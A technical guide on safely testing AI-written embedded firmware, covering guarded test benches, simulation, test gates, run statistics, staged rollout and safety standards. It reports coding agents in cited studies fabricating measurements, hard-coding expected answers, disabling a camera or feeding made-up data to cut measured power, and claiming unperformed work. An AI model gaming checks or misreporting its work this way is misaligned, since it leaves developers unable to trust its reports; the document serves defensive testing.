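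The Pico also provides a physical check, since the tool can flash it only after someone has held down a button on the board while plugging it in. The University of Michigan's instructions for a robot board based on the Pico require a similar step before every flash. An agent cannot press the button, but pressing it doesn't show a person what is in the image. Someone who presses it 50 times a day will probably stop checking what the agent is about to install.

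Tying the approval to one image would be better. The reviewer approves the image's hash at the end of the audit, and the flashing tool, which runs on a computer the agent cannot change, rejects any image with a different hash. The agent could then reinstall the approved image as often as necessary, and the reviewer would need to act only when the code changed.

### Guards for an agent that runs the test bench

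LoopHIL, the system by Shah and colleagues, lets an agent operate a whole bench of radio equipment within limits. Some of the wireless links the agent builds use a tag that has no transmitter. The tag sends data by switching its antenna so that it reflects a steady signal, the carrier, from another radio. If a timer in the tag is off by half a percent, the firmware compiles and runs normally, but the receiver rejects every packet. Finding such a fault requires measurements from outside the tag.

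The agent first turns the user's request into a specification with the frequency, power, data rate and packet format. LoopHIL checks the specification against the bench's limits, which the agent cannot edit, and locks it before testing begins. Each task also has minimum requirements, so an agent whose link fails cannot submit an easier specification.

The agent can operate the equipment only through typed tools, which accept particular kinds of values and return structured results. One tool sets the carrier's frequency and power, and others flash firmware or read the instruments. The agent may write its own scripts to analyse saved data, but these run without access to USB, serial ports or the network. Before a command reaches a device, separate code calculates values such as transmit power, frequency and the share of time spent transmitting. If any exceeds a limit, the code refuses the command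 and returns an error.

LoopHIL then takes its own measurements to check whether the link works. It tests the parts in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, because a wrong carrier would make later measurements misleading. It reports which device is probably at fault, what it measured and how the agent might fix the problem.

Shah and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks. The easiest was to transmit a plain carrier, and the hardest was to send packets from a tag to a commercial receiver. Each model tried each task once with LoopHIL and once with an ordinary coding agent that could access the same hardware. The models completed 19 of 24 runs (79%) with LoopHIL and 13 of 24 (54%) with the ordinary agent. On the hardest task, they completed five of six runs with LoopHIL and one of six with the ordinary agent.

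On the carrier task, the limits also kept every LoopHIL run at the requested power, while the ordinary agents transmitted up to roughly 80 times the requested power (about 19 dB more).

LoopHIL did not stop agents from claiming success without evidence. An independent check of the recorded signals found seven such claims in the ordinary runs and four in the runs with LoopHIL. All came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the ordinary runs, these models wrote the expected answer into the program, reported values that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software. An agent's report therefore cannot replace a reading from an instrument the agent does not control.

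The sample is small, with one run for each combination of model, task and method. Six pairs of model and task succeeded only with LoopHIL, and none succeeded only without it. If LoopHIL made no difference, all six successes would come from the same method about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That figure understates the uncertainty because the same six models attempted all four tasks.

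It is harder to tell which part of LoopHIL helped. The study compared the whole system with an ordinary agent, so the tools, expert notes, specification and checks all changed at once. On the hardest task, Shah and colleagues credit the receiver tools, which meant agents didn't have to configure the commercial receiver from scratch. Those tools would help even without safety limits.

The limits can also miss errors, because LoopHIL computes some of the values it checks from "the parameters its firmware declares". If the firmware declares one switching rate and the tag uses another, the check may approve a signal outside the permitted band. The later measurements could reveal the error, but only after the tag has sent the signal. Similarly, a check on the example board that used the firmware's declared target would approve a target of 60 °C even if a wrong calibration value made the firmware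 hold the block at 85 °C.

A physical limit does not depend on what the firmware declares. For a radio, it could be a fixed attenuator, a component that weakens the signal between the transmitter and the antenna. Checks in code are still useful because they can return the reason for a refusal to the agent and are easier to change.

Further optimisation can break a working design. When Shah and colleagues also asked the agents to reduce the tag's power use on the hardest task, completion with LoopHIL fell from 83% to 17%. The extra work used up time, and some changes altered the tag's timing. LoopHIL's test tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did, so a change could pass the test but stop the receiver from decoding packets. A developer should save each working image before letting an agent optimise it, and test the optimised image with the equipment the product will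 use.

### The case against staying in simulation too long

Some faults appear only on real hardware, so simulation can't fully replace live runs, even though these guards take time to set up. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on tasks such as fitting a neural network into a microcontroller's memory, reducing a board's power use and keeping it cool. Each agent had ten attempts. One group of agents learned only whether each attempt had worked and its score. A second group also had the chip's documentation, and a third had the documentation plus detailed hardware feedback, such as logs, memory use and measured current. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded.

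| Task | Score only | With documentation | With hardware feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector on a MAX78000 | 0% | 3% | 28% |
| Speech model on an STM32N6 | 17% | 19% | 37% |
| Lower peak current | 16% | 38% | 47% |
| Lower energy use | 25% | 38% | 68% |
| Lower temperature, room at 25 °C | 13% | 10% | 27% |
| Lower temperature, surface at 33 °C | 10% | 17% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues' claim that leading models "fail entirely without hardware feedback" is true of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the object detector, the hardest task. With hardware feedback, Gemini succeeded in up to 80% of its attempts, and its best detector scored 18.0 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 14.2 for one by human experts. Some agents succeeded on the other tasks without feedback. Opus reached the lowest peak current of all, 17.6 mA, using only the documentation.

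Measurements helped by showing the agents what the board was doing. A board might hang after a change of clock speed or fail to wake from sleep, even though its firmware had compiled and flashed correctly. The current trace showed when the largest peaks occurred, so an agent could look for the cause in the right part of the program. Some faults came from the hardware itself, such as failed flashing at low voltage and bits corrupted between chips. A simulated machine includes such faults only if its developer thought to add them.

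Still, the study did not compare hardware with a good simulator. Even the agents with the least feedback received a pass-or-fail result and a score from the real test process, and no agent had simulated instruments like those in EmbedGym. The results show that detailed measurements are much more useful than a bare score. A developer should therefore move a few promising programs to guarded hardware once further simulation stops revealing new faults, then use the measurements to correct the simulator.

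Agents can also cheat on real hardware. To lower the measured power, some agents turned off the camera, fed the neural network made-up data or printed messages about work the board had not done. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check the logs and the firmware's behaviour, and reviewed the model's decisions by hand. A controller for the example board could similarly save power by never heating the block, so the developer has to measure the temperature as well as the current.

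### When switching off is not safe

The example board is safe with its heater off, but a drone that switches off its motors in the air will crash. Such a machine needs a second controller that can take over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two machines with a Simplex architecture, in which a neural network normally controls the machine while a separate monitor checks its state. If the state becomes dangerous, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that the developers trust more.

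Both controllers ran on one chip. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, divided the chip's processors and memory into two isolated parts. The neural network ran in one part and could only propose commands. The monitor and the simple controller ran in the other, which was the only part that could operate the motors.

The first machine balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked an index calculated from the angles and speeds of the arm and the pendulum:

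index = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of four measurements, and P is a table of weights that Nesti and colleagues calculated from a model of the pendulum. If the index is below 1, the simple controller should be able to bring the pendulum back to balance. The monitor switches to that controller when the index reaches 1, and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching. If only the pendulum's angle mattered and the simple controller could recover from 10 degrees, the index would be (angle / 10)². The simple controller would then take over at 10 degrees and return control at about 3.2 degrees.

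The monitor also checked that the network was still sending new commands, so it could respond if the network's operating system stalled. In one test, the network made the pendulum less stable after a strong push. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again.

The monitor checks only the current state, so one bad command could move the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should predict the next state. They left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The example board's cut-off does include a prediction, since its trip point allows for the heating that continues until the relay opens.

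The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to define three zones around obstacles. The speed limit was 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, the rover stopped and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. To test the zones, the researchers sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision.

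In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100 ms measuring period. At 3 m/s, the rover could travel 30 cm in that time before braking, so the zones had to cover this distance as well as the braking distance.

Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to a maximum of 2 m/s. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor. However, they had kept the side zones small to avoid false alarms in a corridor only about two metres wide. They considered these zones sufficient because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. The side protection therefore relied partly on a limit inside the untrusted part of the system, and the attack removed that limit. One successful run is weak evidence that the small zones would be safe at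 the higher speed.

Putting both controllers on one chip saves space and weight, but a failure of the chip or its power supply can disable both. It also made the rover harder to build, because the researchers had to divide the sensors, ports and processors between the two controllers. If the example board had to keep a biological sample warm, a second microcontroller with its own sensor would be simpler. It could run a basic thermostat whenever the learned controller failed, and the separate cut-off would stay in place in case the thermostat failed too.

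## Decide when the code may move to the next stage

When the guarded runs go well, somebody has to decide whether the code is ready for ordinary use. By then the developer wants to release it and can easily explain away a bad result. A gate is a set of conditions fixed before anyone has seen the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

### What a gate contains

A gate starts with a claim that a test could disprove. One such claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ten-minute runs heat the block above 80 °C when the room is at 15 to 35 °C and the target is at most 70 °C. A tester can work out from this what to vary, what to measure and how many runs to do, but couldn't from a vague claim such as "the controller is safe".

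The gate then lists the tests needed as evidence, the number of runs and the result that counts as a pass. Each result needs the image hash, board revision and simulator version next to it, so that nobody can use it to approve a different combination.

The gate also specifies who or what produces each result. A learning system's own report doesn't count, because such reports included false claims in the LoopHIL trials. The person who directed the agent should not be the only one judging the results either.

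Finally, the gate includes rules for which results send the code back, and how far. If the block overheats, the code returns to the simulated machine. If the bench thermometer came loose, only that run needs repeating. The developer has to show this from the records, because otherwise any bad result could be blamed on a loose thermometer.

### How control engineers order their tests

Control engineers already test in steps, each of which replaces one more simulated part with a real one.

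| Step | What runs | What surrounds it | Stage for learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | The controller as equations or a block diagram, on a PC | A simulated heater | Simulated machine |
| Software in the loop | The controller's code, compiled for the PC | A simulated heater | Simulated machine |
| Processor in the loop | The finished machine code, on the real chip | A simulated heater on a PC that exchanges data with the chip | Guarded hardware |
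| Hardware in the loop | The finished board | Instruments that imitate the sensor and measure the outputs | Guarded hardware |

Each step changes little, so a new fault is easy to trace. If the controller works on the PC but fails on the chip, the engineer looks first at the compiler, the arithmetic and the timing.

An engineer who designed the controller can move to the real chip early, but learned code has to be audited before the processor test, even though no heater is attached. That test may be the first time a real chip receives a harmful instruction, and on the example board that instruction could set the protection bits.

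The sequence also depends on every step testing the same controller. If a policy keeps learning and updates itself after every run, 300 bench runs test 300 different controllers once each, and none of them is the one that goes on sale. The developer has to freeze the policy before the first gate and keep it frozen until the last.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the code fails in a share p of all runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean series leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

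(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 / n. For 3,000 clean runs, that is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so the same claim would need about 4,700 runs. The developer has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the bound is low enough gives the code extra chances to pass.

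With 20 minutes of cooling after each ten-minute run, 3,000 runs on one real board take about nine weeks. A simulator that works at 100 times real speed takes five hours. Most developers will therefore use the simulator for their 3,000 runs, but the bound then applies only to the simulated board. They need separate evidence of how well that board matches the real one.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If the simulated room was always at 25 °C, the result doesn't show how the code will perform at 35 °C. Runs on one board share a sensor, a heater and any manufacturing defect, so they are not independent evidence about other boards. For a claim about boards in general, n is the number of boards. If 20 boards all work, as many as 14% of the rest could still be bad.

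A board in constant use runs for 144 ten-minute periods a day, so at a rate of 1 in 1,000 it would fail about once a week, and 1,000 boards would have 144 failures a day in total. If the cut-off also failed once in every 1,000 times it was needed, for unrelated reasons, the 1,000 boards would still have about one dangerous failure a week. The developer should therefore work out the acceptable rate from the damage list and the number of devices, then calculate how many runs are needed to test for it. If those runs would take several years, adding a second cut-off is cheaper.

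### Why tests wear out

The formula fails if the developer uses the same tests to improve the code. Suppose a controller fails in 5% of all conditions, and the developer tests it on 300 fixed combinations of room temperature, target and sensor lag. About 15 fail. A coding agent adds a special case for each of the 15, and now all 300 pass. The formula gives a bound of 1% on the failure rate, but the controller still fails in almost 5% of conditions outside the tests. Its chance of passing all of 300 new combinations is about 1 in 5 million.

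A faulty image can also pass by luck, without any special cases. An image that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them. If a search submits 20 such images and each gets its own new runs, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 images, so that each needs about 600 clean runs instead of 300.

Hidden tests prevent the learning system from fitting its code to the answers. For each EmbedGym task, Zhao and colleagues kept the full circuit, a working reference program and the grading tests outside the agent's container. But each reported result gives away a little about the hidden test. In the closed-loop benchmark, agents passed more often when they could resubmit and learn whether each attempt had passed.

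A developer should therefore run the hidden tests only at the gate. If the code fails, the failed cases become practice tests, and the next version gets new hidden ones. In a simulator, generating new conditions takes only another set of random numbers. Bench time is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve a few room temperatures and targets for the hidden tests.

### Checks that accept broken firmware

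The number of clean runs means little if the test can't detect failures. Zhao and colleagues ran EmbedGym's hardware tests on firmware that had passed either of two weaker checks. The first check was only whether the code compiled. Depending on the microcontroller, 29% to 39% of the firmware that passed it failed the hardware tests. In the second check, a language model added lines that print the program's state, then judged the program from that output. Of the firmware that passed this check, 25% to 38% failed the hardware tests.

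The paper also describes these figures as the share of broken firmware that the checks accept, which is a different quantity. Suppose developers submit 60 good firmware images and 40 broken ones, and a check accepts all the good ones and 20 of the broken ones. Then 25% of the accepted images are broken (20 of 80), but the check has accepted 50% of the broken images (20 of 40). The first figure depends on how many broken images developers submit, so it can fall because they submit fewer, even if the check is no better at catching them.

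New tests also need to be checked. When Zhao and colleagues had AI agents build 26 more tasks, 52 of the 58 corrections on the first microcontroller were to the tests. Some tests accepted constant or outdated output, and others rejected correct programs because their time limits were too strict. Before relying on a gate, the developer should submit firmware with known faults. On the example board, one image could always report 60 °C and another could save the target on every pass. If the tests accept either image, their earlier passing results are not evidence that the code works.

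In *Autopilots Need Parachutes*, Morabito and Wu (2026) found that code can also compile and run without following its intended logic. They built an automated pipeline at the French research institute Eurecom and the University of Helsinki. In it, language models prepare data, convert a neural network to fit a small device, and write the program that runs the network on it. Ordinary tools compile or run each result, and if there is an error, the model gets up to five chances to fix it.

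One task was to identify fruit with a colour sensor on an Arduino microcontroller board. GPT-4o completed the whole pipeline in 9 of 30 runs. It got through the first two steps in 27 runs, but 18 of those failed at the step of writing the firmware. Phi-4, a smaller model, completed one run. Both models are old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

Morabito and Wu describe silent failures, where a result looks correct but does not work properly on the device, as a bigger problem than generating code. To look for hidden differences, they used a model called CodeBERT to score how closely each program that had compiled and run resembled a trusted version. Many scored about 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, but some differed noticeably from the trusted logic while still producing valid output. Morabito and Wu recommend that a person inspect such programs.

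A similarity score is weak evidence by itself, because a correct program can be unlike the reference. A harmful program can also be almost identical to it. The heater driver with 0x24 in place of 0x20 differs from the safe version by one character. The score is more useful for deciding which programs to read first.

The gate should also record how many attempts the model needed, because each retry gives a faulty program another chance to pass. When the same pipeline wrote Python programs for a Raspberry Pi, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B eventually succeeded in 77% of its runs, but only 17% of those successes came on the first attempt. If a faulty program has a 10% chance of passing a check, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five different faulty programs will pass.

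### What reopens a gate

Approval at a gate covers one image on one board design for one kind of use. If any of these changes, some of the evidence no longer applies.

| Change | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|
| New firmware, even by one line | Every gate, starting in the simulated machine |
| Retrained model | The same, because the model's numbers are part of the program |
| New compiler or build settings | Compare the binaries; if they differ, treat the result as new firmware |
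| New board revision or substitute part | The damage list and the simulator's models, then every gate |
| Hotter rooms or higher targets | The calculations and tests that assumed the old range |
| Fault in the simulator or a test | Every gate that relied on it |

Rechecking the code after a correction takes less work if the tests run automatically. After a one-line correction, the simulator can repeat its 3,000 runs in an afternoon, and reviewers can concentrate on the changed line and whatever depends on it.

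A learning system's good record is not enough to show that its code is ready for the next stage, because that record may not carry over to different hardware. In Morabito and Wu's tests, the model Gemma-3-27B wrote working programs in 80% of its runs for a Raspberry Pi but only 7% for a Coral board with a dedicated AI processor. Most of the other models did better on the Coral, so a developer could not have predicted the result from the hardware alone.

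The "killer poke" of the Commodore PET, a 1977 home computer, shows why a new hardware revision needs new tests. Early models waited to write to the screen's memory until the display wasn't reading it, because writing during a read caused specks of static. Programmers discovered that changing one control register removed the wait. Text and graphics then appeared about twice as fast, with a little static, and some games used the trick.

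Commodore later redesigned the video circuit so it no longer needed the wait. On the new machines, the same register setting interfered with the signal that controls the picture's vertical position, and the picture shrank vertically, sometimes to one very bright line. Owners feared that the line would burn the screen or that the conflicting signals would damage the display's electronics. The trick's name comes from POKE, the BASIC command that writes to an address.

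The danger to the screen remains unproven, but the trick shows how an approval can become outdated. The games had not changed and had worked on many machines. If a developer had approved one of them on an early PET, the approval would still have been correct for that PET but would not have applied to the new one.

### Release the code to a few devices first

Limited deployment exposes the code to conditions that nobody thought to test, such as a board next to a radiator. Suppose the developer sends the new firmware to 20 example boards, which together run for 86,400 ten-minute periods over 30 days. If none overheats, the bound on failures per period falls to about 1 in 29,000, assuming the periods are independent. But with only 20 boards, a defect that affects 1% of all boards has an 18% chance of appearing. A second group of 300 boards raises that to 95%.

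The developer also keeps some similar boards on the old firmware for comparison. In June 2026, owners of Samsung's Galaxy S23 phone reported permanent coloured lines on their screens after a software update. Some screens fail anyway, so such reports can't show whether the update caused the lines. Comparing similar phones with and without the update would help to find out.

Each board should report its highest temperature, its restarts, any cut-off trips and the number of writes to its settings memory. A board that has made 3,000 writes in 30 days would, at that rate, wear out this memory in under three years. The developer decides in advance which reported events stop the release, such as a single cut-off trip.

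Stopping is more useful if the boards can return to the old firmware. Commonly, each board stores both the old and new images. The bootloader starts the new image with a timer running, and the new image must confirm within, say, a minute that it can read the sensor and control the heater. If it doesn't, the timer resets the board and the bootloader starts the old image.

This protects against firmware that hangs at startup, but firmware with a fault that appears after a week will already have passed the check. The developer therefore also needs a way to order a rollback remotely. The old firmware must be able to read any settings the new firmware has saved, and the heater has to stay off during the change. An update should never replace the bootloader along with the firmware, because the rollback depends on the bootloader.

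### May the device keep learning?

The safest approach is for the device to only record data. The developer retrains the controller on the recordings elsewhere and sends the result through the gates as new firmware. This is slow, but people know which program each board is running.

A device can also adjust a few numbers within fixed limits. The example board could estimate its own heat loss and use the estimate to decide when to reduce power. If the fixed code keeps the estimate between 0.1 and 0.5 W per kelvin, the developer can test the controller across that whole range before release. The tests have to include estimates that are wrong for the board and estimates that jump suddenly, since a loose sensor could cause both. A reset should restore the original value.

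If a device can learn without restriction, nobody can test its future controllers in advance. An independent cut-off can still prevent the known kinds of overheating, so the device need not be dangerous. But a failure rate measured last month applies only to the controller the device had then, and the developer can no longer claim that the gates approved the current one.

### What the standards and the law require

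IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as a cut-off. It isn't a law, though laws and contracts can refer to it. It defines four safety integrity levels. At the lowest, a protection that acts only when needed must fail less than one time in ten. Thirty trips without a failure would support that figure. A safety function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Supporting that figure would take 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years on one board. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how people design, analyse and document the system.

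As of October 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published one. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and publication should follow in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The new edition adds requirements on how independent safety assessors must be. Another part revises the guidance on "proven in use", the argument that a component is reliable because it has worked well in service. New firmware weakens that argument because the component earned its service record running different code.

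The third edition also clarifies how the standard applies to AI, which it divides into software technology classes. Roughly, existing safety standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional methods. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I, and class II if the developer also follows ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. The scope mainly covers harm to people and the environment, but developers may also use the standard to protect equipment.

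TS 22440 will build on an ISO/IEC technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the planned first part as covering AI inside a safety function, conventional protections around an AI system, and the use of AI to design or check safety functions. The example board's cut-off is a conventional protection, but if a coding agent wrote the cut-off's firmware, the rules on using AI to design safety functions would matter too. The specification is unfinished, and its third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

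The European Union sets binding rules for machinery in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

The regulation has special rules for machine learning in safety functions. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" among the products that an outside body must assess. The same applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, explains in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that the manufacturer's risk assessment must also consider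 how a self-evolving machine will behave after its sale, and that a machine must store data whenever its safety software makes a decision.

In 2026, the European Union also changed how its AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI will now apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add them to that regulation's safety requirements in further legal acts, which should apply by 2 August 2028. The change did not postpone the Machinery Regulation itself, as the testing company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

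The example board has no moving parts, so it is not a machine by itself, but it could become part of one, such as a packaging machine that seals plastic with heat. A conventional cut-off would then simplify the assessment, because the rule on self-evolving safety components should not apply if the cut-off alone performs the safety function. A manufacturer who puts a learned model in the safety function should consult an assessment body early, even if the model is frozen, because "self-evolving" could be read to include frozen models.

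### A completed gate sheet

The sheet below covers the example board's move from guarded hardware to limited deployment, and its results are invented. It applies to the image whose hash begins 7c1e, on board revision B, in rooms at 15 to 35 °C and with targets up to 70 °C. The cut-off trips at a reading of 77 °C. This allows 2 K for the warming that a 44 W heater causes during three seconds of sensor lag and one second of reaction time, and another 1 K for sensor error.

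| Claim | Evidence and result | Produced by | What sends the code back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated runs cause damage | 3,000 new hidden runs; no failures | Test computer that the agent cannot reach | Any damage: return to the simulated machine |
| The tests recognise faults from the damage list | 20 images with planted faults; all rejected | Engineer who did not write the tests | Any faulty image accepted: repair the tests and repeat every run |
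| Every hardware write has a documented purpose, and the settings memory gets at most 24 writes a day | Line-by-line review and two builds; no open questions, matching hashes | Two reviewers who did not direct the agent | An unexplained write: return to the simulated machine |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 guarded runs on these ten boards overheat the block or trip the cut-off | 300 ten-minute runs; no failures, highest temperature 71.4 °C | Separate thermometer and logger | Any failure: correct the simulator, then retrain |
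| The cut-off works when the controller fails | 30 trips at full power with faulty test firmware; highest temperature 78.6 °C | Bench engineer | Any reading above 80 °C: redesign the cut-off |
| A board can return to its old firmware | Two failed updates on each of ten boards; all recovered with the heater off | Bench engineer | Any board that needs a programmer: repair the bootloader |

The product's safety lead approves the image for use on 20 boards for 30 days. The approval ends early if a cut-off trips, a board averages more than 24 writes a day, or anyone changes the image, the board or the permitted conditions.
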